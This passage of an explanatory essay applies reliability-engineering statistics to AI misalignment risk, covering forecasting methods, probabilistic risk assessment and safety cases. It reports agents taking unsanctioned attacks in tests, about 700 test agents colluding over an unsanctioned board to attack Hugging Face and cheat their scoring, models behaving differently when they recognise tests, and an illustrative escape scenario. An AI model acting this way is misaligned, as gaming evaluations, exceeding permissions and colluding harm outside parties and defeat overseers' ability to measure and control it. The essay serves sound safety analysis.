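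Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, accepts the measurements but not the conclusion that regulators should concentrate on preventing accidents. She argues that the study measures whether a model's answers agree with one another, and so misses a model whose answers are consistent but drift away from reality. (She has founded a venture that offers a way to detect such drift.) Her criticism is too strong for tasks with known answers, where steady drift would show up as bias. It is fair for the open-ended work that companies increasingly give to AI systems, because that work has no answer key.

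### "Random" does not mean random hardware failure

An error that appears on one run and not on the next can be treated as random when calculating its frequency, but it is not a random hardware failure in the sense of IEC 61508, because no part has degraded. The software draws its random choices from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, so with the same weights, prompt, seed and arithmetic, the model would make the same error again. Restarting the model or replacing the computer would not remove the error. Removing it would require a design change, either to the model, its instructions or the way the software draws answers.

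*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests three possible causes. An agent may lose track of a warning it read thousands of words earlier, never look for information that would have revealed the danger, or weigh the danger wrongly even with all the facts. The post proposes repeating the warning just before the decision, or giving the agent a way to ask for more information, to see which errors disappear. It reports no results from such a test, and the author's guess that lost warnings explain most of the variance is untested. But each cause would call for a different change to the design, as systematic failures do.

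The phrase "industrial accidents" can mislead here too. Design faults present in every copy of the software contributed to two such accidents, those of the Therac-25 and Ariane 5.

The difference between consistent and inconsistent errors does affect which safeguards will work. Take two models that each answer 1% of yes-or-no questions wrongly. The erratic model has a 1% chance of error on every prompt, independently on each run. The consistent model always errs on the same 1% of prompts and never on the others. A designer runs each model three times per prompt and takes the majority answer:

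```
erratic:     3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, or about 0.03%
consistent:  1%
```

The vote makes the erratic model more than thirty times as reliable and does nothing for the consistent one. Real models are likely to fall somewhere between, with some prompts riskier than others. Every row in this table has the same error rate on a single run:

| How the errors are spread | Single run | Incoherence | Majority of three |
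|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance on every prompt | 1% | 99% | 0.03% |
| 10% chance on one prompt in 10 | 1% | 90% | 0.28% |
| 50% chance on one prompt in 50 | 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 80% chance on one prompt in 80 | 1% | 20% | 1.12% |
| Certain on one prompt in 100 | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Voting makes things worse in the fourth row, since the model is usually wrong on the prompts that cause trouble. A designer can't work out which row applies from a single error rate, so she has to repeat individual prompts, as Hägele and colleagues did. They also tested a kind of vote by averaging the probabilities from up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question. The variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. They warn that averaging is often impractical for agents, because an agent's actions can't be undone and tried again.

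If a consistent model always fails on the same 1% of prompts, testers who try 300 prompts outside that 1% will never see an error, however often they repeat those prompts. An erratic model with a 1% chance of failing on any prompt would have a 95% chance of making at least one error on any 300 prompts. A malicious user who discovers one of the consistent model's bad prompts can also make it fail every time.

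### Ten runs in 122

The exact binomial interval gives the range of failure rates that are reasonably compatible with AISI's count. Its lower end is the rate at which ten or more bad runs in 122 would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which ten or fewer would. For all the runs together, it extends from 4.0% to 14.6%. Two models accounted for all ten bad runs:

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
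|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

These intervals are valid only if the runs were a Bernoulli process, and AISI's account shows that they were not. Each run has a beginning and an end, so it can be counted as a trial, but the chance of failure was not the same in every run. The 8.2% figure combines runs from seven models, and it would probably have been much higher if AISI had used Mythos 5 for all of them. AISI also used two simulated networks. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made it appear to the agent that the task could not be solved within the rules, which may have encouraged it to break them.

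The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. Ladkin's shutdown device started every trial with an empty memory, whereas AISI's agents started in fresh sandboxes (isolated computing environments) but shared an internet that was not reset between runs. If the 122 runs provided only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 2.7% to 18.1%. Halving the number is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the dependence.

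Scoring the runs was harder than scoring a valve, which either closes or stays open. AISI searched the records with automated tools and had experts read them, but it had not been watching for this behaviour during the runs. It is also checking past evaluations for similar actions that nobody noticed. OpenAI, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol, notes that the prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not explain how they might use the open internet. So part of the boundary they crossed was missing from their instructions. Leveson would see this as a gap in the requirements, but the runs were still failures under Littlewood and Strigini's definition, which is based on the effect on people.

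Finally, the agents' conditions were far from normal use. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous hacking. The institute says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The result shows only that the behaviour is possible and that Mythos 5 took such actions in roughly one run in five in this exercise.

In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The comparison covers only this kind of test.

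In another simulation, Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, reports 34 serious warnings for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol. That is about 6 per 10,000 tasks for Astra and, if Sol had the same tasks, about 13 for Sol. Astra looks worse than its predecessors in AISI's test, but both results can be right, for the same reason that the shutdown program failed fifty times as often at plant B as at plant A.

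The large simulation has enough tasks to estimate a rate usefully. Zero serious violations in 54,218 tasks would support a rate below about 1 in 18,000 with 95% confidence. But that figure would apply to customers only as far as the simulated tasks, tools and permissions matched theirs. Socket cautions that Astra's better results do not establish that it will stay within its permissions in every environment.

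### Copies that act together

Engineers worry about identical channels because one flaw can defeat them all. Copies of an AI agent can also fail together because they communicate. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days' work at OpenAI's offices by two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

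About 1,200 agents were working in separate sandboxes, and OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in the evaluation, and that they then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheats.

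As evidence about how often a group of agents will attack someone, the incident is closer to a single observation than to 1,200 independent trials. The 700 agents took part in one attack, and their decisions depended on messages from the others. Without the board, there might have been no joint attack at all. Treating the incident as 700 failures in 1,200 trials would give an interval of about 55.5% to 61%, which is too narrow because the calculation assumes that the agents acted independently.

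Measuring agents one at a time could be just as misleading. Suppose an isolated agent starts an attack in one run out of 1,000. Among 1,200 such agents, there is a 70% chance that at least one starts an attack, and most likely only one or two will. If the agents can communicate, one that starts an attack may recruit hundreds of others. The group's behaviour then depends on how readily agents join in, which tests of isolated agents do not measure.

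About 500 of the agents did not join. The LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* describes one that refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. So dependence between copies can be strong but not total. A designer might still hope to use some copies to watch the others, but she could not multiply their failure probabilities as if they were independent.

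### Models that recognise tests

A misbehaviour rate measured in a test applies to real use only if the test resembles real use. A language model can detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The measured rate can then be misleading, because signs of a test, such as an artificial company name or a suspiciously convenient password, affect whether the model misbehaves and are far more common in tests than in real use.

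Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. Testers run 30,000 tests without seeing any misbehaviour. For a program that treated tests and real demands alike, this would support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. For the model, only the tests it failed to recognise provide evidence about its behaviour in use:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests that provide evidence | Rate they support with 95% confidence |
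|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | below 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 3,000 | below 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 300 | below 1 in 100 |
| All | 0 | no limit |

The last column gives the rate of misbehaviour when the model does not think it is being tested. Running more tests helps in the middle rows but not in the last row. Making the tests more realistic helps in all of these rows.

This also bears on the argument between RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein about "deceptive schemers", models that hide their real aims while people are watching. Sohl-Dickstein says such a model fits his framework because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, and its errors would be mostly bias. RobertM, answering another commenter, wrote that such models look friendly while someone is measuring them. Both are right, because the bias would appear on prompts that the test did not include.

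Testers don't know which row of the table applies to their model. One approach is to search the reasoning that many models write out before they act for remarks about being tested. In safety documentation that covers GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measures how often a model considers, in its written reasoning, how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI separately identifies cases in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the evaluation. It notes that it measures only what the model writes down. A model might react to signs of a test without mentioning them, so a low count does not show that it treats tests and real use alike. Records can also be false. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts examined in METR's investigation were spoofed.

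Tests can also overstate the rate of misaligned behaviour in use, because an agent that thinks it is in a game may do things it would not do to real people. AISI cannot yet tell how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, and describes the evidence as mixed. If they did believe it, Mythos 5's rate of one run in five may be too high for situations it takes to be real. But the people the agents contacted were real, so their mistake would not have protected those people.

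### Differences between models and between training runs

Rates of misbehaviour vary between models, but not always by much. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often five models broke the rules or took forbidden shortcuts in AISI's hacking tests. The rates ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of its runs but attacked targets on the live internet in only one run of 35. Different definitions of misbehaviour can therefore give very different rates for the same model.

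Such comparisons mix many causes, since the models differ in size, training data and methods. To isolate the effect of chance, someone would have to train several models that differ only in their random seed and measure misaligned behaviour in each. Hägele and colleagues cite work by Bui and colleagues on ordinary tasks, which found that models trained with different seeds can be equally accurate and still disagree on 70% of individual predictions. If misaligned behaviour varies as much, a safety test of one model would be weak evidence about a retrained version, even if both had the same benchmark scores. The British nuclear industry's rule that a changed program is a new program would then make sense for retrained models.

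How much this matters depends on how often a badly trained model would misbehave. Suppose, for illustration, that one training run in ten produces a faulty model, which misbehaves in 10% of its runs, and the other nine produce harmless models. Before any tests, a new model has a 1% chance of misbehaving on its next run. A faulty model would have only about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 independent tests for misbehaviour. If a new model passes all 50, the chance that it is faulty falls from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 1,700. But if a faulty model misbehaves in only one run out of 100,000, or only when it rates the chance that it is being tested as near zero, passing the same 50 tests leaves the chance that the new model is faulty at almost exactly 1 in 10.

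## Attempts to put a probability on catastrophic misalignment

A catastrophe caused by misaligned AI would probably be much rarer than the misbehaviour that testers have counted so far. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) quotes a definition of catastrophic harm as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Nobody has recorded a misaligned AI system doing harm on that scale, so researchers cannot estimate the probability by counting cases. They have instead tried to extrapolate from small failures, or to build an estimate from judgements about the steps that would lead to a disaster.

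### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A model may refuse every dangerous request in a test and still comply with one after release, when it receives millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, tries to predict such failures from the test alone. Its method relies on the fact that a prompt the model refused once may produce something harmful on the thousandth try. A prompt's elicitation probability is the share of runs in which it leads to the behaviour, the same quantity as r(i) in the formula for a language model's rate of misbehaviour.

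Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of 100 to 1,000 prompts and estimate each one's elicitation probability, p.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points.
5. Extend the line to find the score that only one prompt in 100,000, say, will reach, and convert it back into a probability.

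The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a shorter record. The line means that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the number of zeros in the worst prompt's probability by the same fraction, where 1 in 10,000 has four zeros and 1 in a million has six.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. The zeros have gone from six to four, so the fraction is two-thirds, and the next value has 2.67 zeros, or 1 in 460. The last column of the table shows what happens if the second measurement is 1 in 100,000 instead:

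| Number of prompts | Worst prompt | Worst prompt, with one measurement changed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 | 1 in 780 |

A tenfold difference in one measurement has become a fiftyfold difference in the forecast. Fitting the line to ten points makes it less sensitive to any one measurement, but Jones and colleagues still warn that their forecasts depend on which prompts happen to be in the sample.

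They first tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured how likely four Claude models were to write one fixed sentence containing the information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all settings, 72% were, and some very large misses raised the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the equivalent of a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

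Their other experiment was closer to misalignment. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as one telling the model to act as a health assistant, and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions with two possible answers, one of which would gain the model power, keep it running or move its weights elsewhere. The researchers were most interested in samples in which no instructions made this misaligned answer the likelier one. From these samples, they forecast how often instructions in a larger set would make it likelier, and were wrong by a factor of about 11 on average. They caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in open-ended work.

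The forecasts assume that later prompts will come from the same distribution as the test prompts. A new use for the model, or an attacker who learns from failed attempts, breaks that assumption. Jones and colleagues also checked their forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test.

A more basic problem for catastrophic misalignment is that the method works only if rarer prompts continue a trend already visible in the sample. It would not work on the shutdown program at plant A, which fails on 1 demand in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 demands has a 90% chance of containing none that cause a failure. Every measured probability would then be zero, leaving no trend to extrapolate. A model that behaves well until it sees a particular sign, such as evidence that nobody is testing it, could produce the same result.

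Measuring small elicitation probabilities requires many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five openly available models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose the most likely next token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it chose tokens at random in the usual way.

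Angell and colleagues avoid so many repetitions by using importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a certain harmful answer in one run out of 10, and the original would give it in one out of 100,000. The answer is then 10,000 times more likely in the altered model, so each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful answer. If it appears 50 times in 500 runs, the estimate for the original model is 50 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 500, or 1 in 100,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer runs than plain repetition, and it also worked for two kinds of misaligned behaviour, flattering the user and making things up.

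But they needed examples of harmful answers to work out the alteration, and nobody has examples of a catastrophe. A limited number of runs will probably miss any kind of harm that the alteration doesn't make more common. Another model judged which answers were harmful, and Angell and colleagues warn that such a judge could miss harm done by a strong misaligned system.

Angell and colleagues also found that small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. They had a model rewrite 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without any tricks. One rewrite of a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from about 1 in a million to 19%. They used 30% of the rewritten questions to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. But they divided the rewrites at random, so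 almost every original question had versions in both groups. The result supports forecasts about new wordings of familiar questions, but not about new subjects.

### Pathways to a catastrophe

A harmful answer would lead to thousands of deaths only after many further steps, such as getting past safeguards and gaining access to something dangerous. Analysts of nuclear plants use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to combine such steps. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment have tried to do the same for AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025).

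A standard fault tree isn't enough to estimate the probability of catastrophic misalignment. An analyst can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these. A capable AI system may also find a route to failure that the analysts left out of the tree.

Their assessment therefore starts with what the system can do:

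1. Assessors go through the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the access it has, and list the hazards that each could create. This is meant to stop them from considering only the risks people usually talk about.
2. For each hazard, they trace the chain of causes from the system to harm in society.
3. They break complicated scenarios into smaller parts and estimate likelihood and severity, using reference scales with examples.
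4. They compare these estimates with test results and revise one in the light of the other. For unauthorised access to sensitive data, for example, analysts would work out possible routes and testers would find out which ones succeed.
5. They record their evidence, assumptions and reasoning.
6. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card for the whole system.

Assessors estimate the probabilities themselves. Tests inform their estimates, but unprecedented events have few or no past cases to count. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask for broad ranges, for example a factor of ten wide, instead of single figures.

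A made-up pathway shows what such bands can and can't do. Suppose a company uses a model to write software, and assessors consider whether it might escape and cause a catastrophe. Each likelihood below assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Likelihood | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has given the model an aim that escape would serve | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | judgement about the training |
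| Within a year, it tries to copy itself to outside computers | 1 in 10 to certain | tests, if it does not recognise them |
| The company's safeguards fail to stop it | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | trial attacks on the safeguards |
| It goes on to cause a catastrophe | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | judgement about society's defences |
| **All four steps** | **1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000** | |

Each band covers a factor of ten, but the result covers a factor of 10,000. If trial attacks showed that the safeguards fail once in 50 attempts, the result would still cover a factor of 1,000, because nobody can run a comparable trial for the first and last steps. The true values are unlikely to lie at the same end of every band by chance, but an assessor who is too optimistic about one step may well be too optimistic about all of them.

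The table also depends on the assumption that the trial attackers are as resourceful as the model will be. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge this kind of difficulty when they compare assessing modern AI to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. The chain of steps is still useful because a critic can point to the step she disagrees with and say why.

### Degrees of belief in a safety case

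A developer can also make a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and then ask how much confidence it deserves. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) did this in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, using Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases. The method treats confidence in a safety case's main claim as a degree of belief.

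Barrett and colleagues use the example of people who misuse a model for cyberattacks. They support their main claim, that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk, with an "inability" argument that the model could not give attackers significant help. They chose cyber misuse partly because people understand this risk relatively well, so any difficulty they met would probably be worse for misalignment.

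They took a small fragment of the case, with seven parts that all had to be true, and asked how confident a developer must be in each part to be 95% confident in the whole. Assurance 2.0 offers two ways to calculate this. One multiplies the confidences, which assumes that the parts are independent. The other adds up the doubts, which is safe even if they are not:

```
c = confidence in each of the seven parts

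multiplying:     c⁷ = 0.95                 c = 99.3%
adding doubts:   1 − 7 × (1 − c) = 0.95    c = 99.3%
```

If the developer were 95% confident in each part, its confidence in the whole fragment would be only 70% if it multiplied the probabilities, or 65% if it added up the doubts. For a 100-part argument, it would need 99.95% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3% confidence in a part to be very hard to justify, especially for claims about the future. They add that separate arguments for the same claim might make the task easier, since if one failed, the others could still support the claim.

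Barrett and colleagues also looked for a repeatable way to estimate the probabilities of the individual parts. They adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts make estimates, read one another's reasons and revise, by replacing the experts with language models. Anyone can rerun such a panel and inspect its reasoning, but the result may still be wrong. Copies of one model may share the same error, just as two channels running the same program share its faults.

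Confidence in a safety claim is different from the probability of an accident, although both are expressed as percentages. Barrett and colleagues illustrate such confidence with a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun have been right 19 times out of 20. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are. The forecaster can calculate that figure from past forecasts, but there is no comparable record of safety cases for advanced AI.

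The difference between confidence in a claim and the probability it states matters most when that probability is small. Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its model has less than a 1 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe this year. This leaves a 5% chance that the claim is wrong, and the claim puts no limit on the danger in that case. If the danger would then be 1 in 10, the overall chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 200 (5% of 1 in 10), and almost none of it comes from the 1 in a million.

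The argument that a model is unable to do serious harm will also stop working as models improve. A developer whose model could do such harm has to argue instead that safeguards will control it or that it can be trusted. Barrett and colleagues mention both kinds of argument but assess neither.

### Does a probability help anyone find the fault?

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that methods from hardware safety are unlikely to uncover the design problems that make AI dangerous. One of her examples is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list a system's components, the ways each can fail and the consequences. This method works when engineers know what each component is for and how often it fails. Software failures are systematic, and Khlaaf considers it "technically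 infeasible" to measure software's safety as if its failures were random.

The usual alternative for software is a strict development process, which Khlaaf calls "Production Excellence", but she doubts that it will carry over to machine learning. Static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing either do not apply to learned models or have no developed equivalent for them. Even if equivalents were developed, a model's design would still determine only how it learns, not what it learns.

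Khlaaf is right that developers can know how often a model fails without knowing why, for example if one set of instructions in 100,000 leads it to seek power. But the method of Jones and colleagues also gives developers a list of the worst prompts, which is a good place to start looking for the cause. Wisakanto and colleagues also answer part of her objection, since their assessors search for hazards before estimating anything.

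Khlaaf objects to relying on failure rates to discover hazards, but she still uses rough likelihoods to rank hazards found by other means. In one of her examples, a language model writes biased text that harms some groups more than others. She rates the severity as "critical" and the likelihood as "occasional", which means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. Her template combines the two into an index so that developers know which hazards to deal with first. She leaves it to future research to work out how to determine the likelihood.

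Her main proposal is that developers define the conditions in which an AI system is meant to operate, as makers of self-driving cars do, and assess each application separately. She points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design, not a generic vehicle. By that standard, a single probability of catastrophe for a general-purpose model would be incomplete, like a pfd for the shutdown program given without specifying the plant.

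Khlaaf also treats alignment as a requirement for a system, and safety as the prevention of harm, including harm from a system that meets its requirements. A model could do exactly what its developers intended and still contribute to a disaster, and even a perfect estimate of the risk from misalignment would not cover that case.

### Residual risk

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, demanded that developers publish a number for their residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after they have taken all their safety measures.

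Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, also want developers to document residual risk and to name someone responsible for accepting it. But they expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for systems as uncertain as advanced AI. They regard qualitative argument as an accepted way to assess risk if it covers the system's whole life. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it passed its final tests.

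In one example with numbers, Feakins and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that a training method reduced scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. However, the 1% would be a rate of misbehaviour in tests. The chance of a catastrophe could be far lower, or it could be higher than the drop suggests if the training taught the model to hide its misbehaviour.

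They also point out that if someone counts the severity of human extinction as infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero gives an infinite risk. A chance of 1 in a billion would then be no better than 1 in 10. As a remedy, they propose the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires a company to keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But if the severity is infinite, no cost is disproportionate to any reduction, so someone must still give the disaster a finite weight or set a limit on its probability.

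### "Very low" and "low"

Developers have mostly described the risk in words. In its system cards, which are reports on its models, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "very low" in July 2026 and "low" in September. These ratings show that the assessed risk rose, but not by how much.

OpenAI published guidelines for safer training on 29 September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes measures for alignment training, containment and monitoring. For example, developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating and keep records that agents can't alter. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds for blocking models that do so too often. None of the measures in the newspaper's account involves a probability of catastrophe. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult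 to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI was using safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and access. OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that others can help if one fails. But a capable misaligned model could be a common cause of failure in several layers if it escaped its sandbox and hid its intentions from the monitors. OpenAI reports that it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes, which is one way to look for such weaknesses.

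### How far the ratings resemble systematic capability

Like systematic capability (SC) in IEC 61508, a rating of "low" expresses confidence in a system based on how people built it and what evidence they collected, and neither is a failure rate. OpenAI's measures also fit exida's division of the work behind an SC into fault avoidance (alignment training) and fault control (containment and monitoring).

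Feakins and colleagues also compare safety integrity levels (SILs) to the levels that Anthropic and Google DeepMind use for dangerous capabilities. The companies' levels determine how strong a model's safeguards must be, just as a SIL determines how dependable a safety function must be. A rating of "low" is more like SC, because it describes what the developer believes it has achieved.

The resemblance is weaker in how an element earns an SC. Engineers have decades of experience with the development techniques in Route 1S, and aviation's record suggests that careful development works, even if nobody knows how much each technique contributes. Methods for aligning AI have no such record. OpenAI expects its recommended practices to change as it learns more, and it restructured its research systems after the July attack on Hugging Face. Sandboxes and access controls have a longer history in computer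 security, but mostly against human attackers and ordinary malware.

Route 2S requires a history of operation under similar conditions. AI models get far more use in a month than most industrial controllers get in their lifetimes. But developers replace them quickly, and a new model may behave differently from the last. The history also consists mainly of everyday requests, so it provides little evidence about situations in which a model could gain a lot by disobeying, where a catastrophe would be most likely to begin.

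Route 3S, which covers existing software that was not developed to the standard, is the closest match for an AI model, but it still assumes the assessor has a specification to check the software against. A developer can write down how it wants a model to behave, but nobody can trace that document through the model's weights as an engineer can trace a requirement through code.

An SC also covers only specified uses, whereas companies sell general-purpose models for almost any task. The standard's tables are public, so two assessors can at least check whether a team used the techniques for SC 3. Barrett and colleagues note that no standard yet specifies how much assurance an advanced AI system needs for a given level of risk, which leaves each developer to decide for itself.

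OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on ISO 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. Khlaaf distinguishes such standards from risk assessment, because a company can have a good process for managing its risks without knowing how large they are.

### A rough number or a word

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that words like "low" can hide disagreements. One engineer may call a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe "low", while another uses the same word for 1 in a million. If five companies each run such a risk every year for ten years, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9% using the first engineer's figure and 1 in 20,000 using the second's. Governments would probably respond very differently to these two totals, but they can't calculate either from the word "low".

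Estimating a number also forces people to state their assumptions, which Wisakanto and colleagues complain that current assessments often leave undocumented. In the escape example, an assessor has to say how likely the training was to produce a dangerous aim and how often the safeguards would fail. Someone who only writes "low" can skip both questions. Barrett and colleagues found the probabilities hard to justify but still concluded that estimating them can improve a safety case.

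People may remember the number and forget the assumptions. In the escape example, the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 1 in 100,000. If a company published only that figure, readers might take it for a measurement, even though the assessors' own bands allow a value a hundred times higher. A verbal rating would at least look like a judgement. The makers of the Therac-25 trusted figures such as 10⁻¹¹ that had no evidence behind them.

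Publishing the whole range, with the reasons for each step, avoids much of this. It does not help if the assessors have left out a pathway, because no band in the table allows for that. If a regulator used the range as a pass mark, companies would also have a reason to choose favourable assumptions, and the regulator would have little evidence to challenge those assumptions for steps that nobody can test.

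Forecasts of smaller events would be easier to check. A developer could publish its probability that, within a year, one of its agents will break out of a sandbox or attack an outside company during a test. Such events happen, so after a few years people could compare the forecasts with the record. Good forecasts of these events would not prove that the same team was right about catastrophes, but bad ones would be a reason to distrust it. If a developer had given a 1 in 1,000 chance to an incident like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, that incident would have been strong evidence against its methods. If it had only written "very low", people could not have judged how strongly the incident counted against them.
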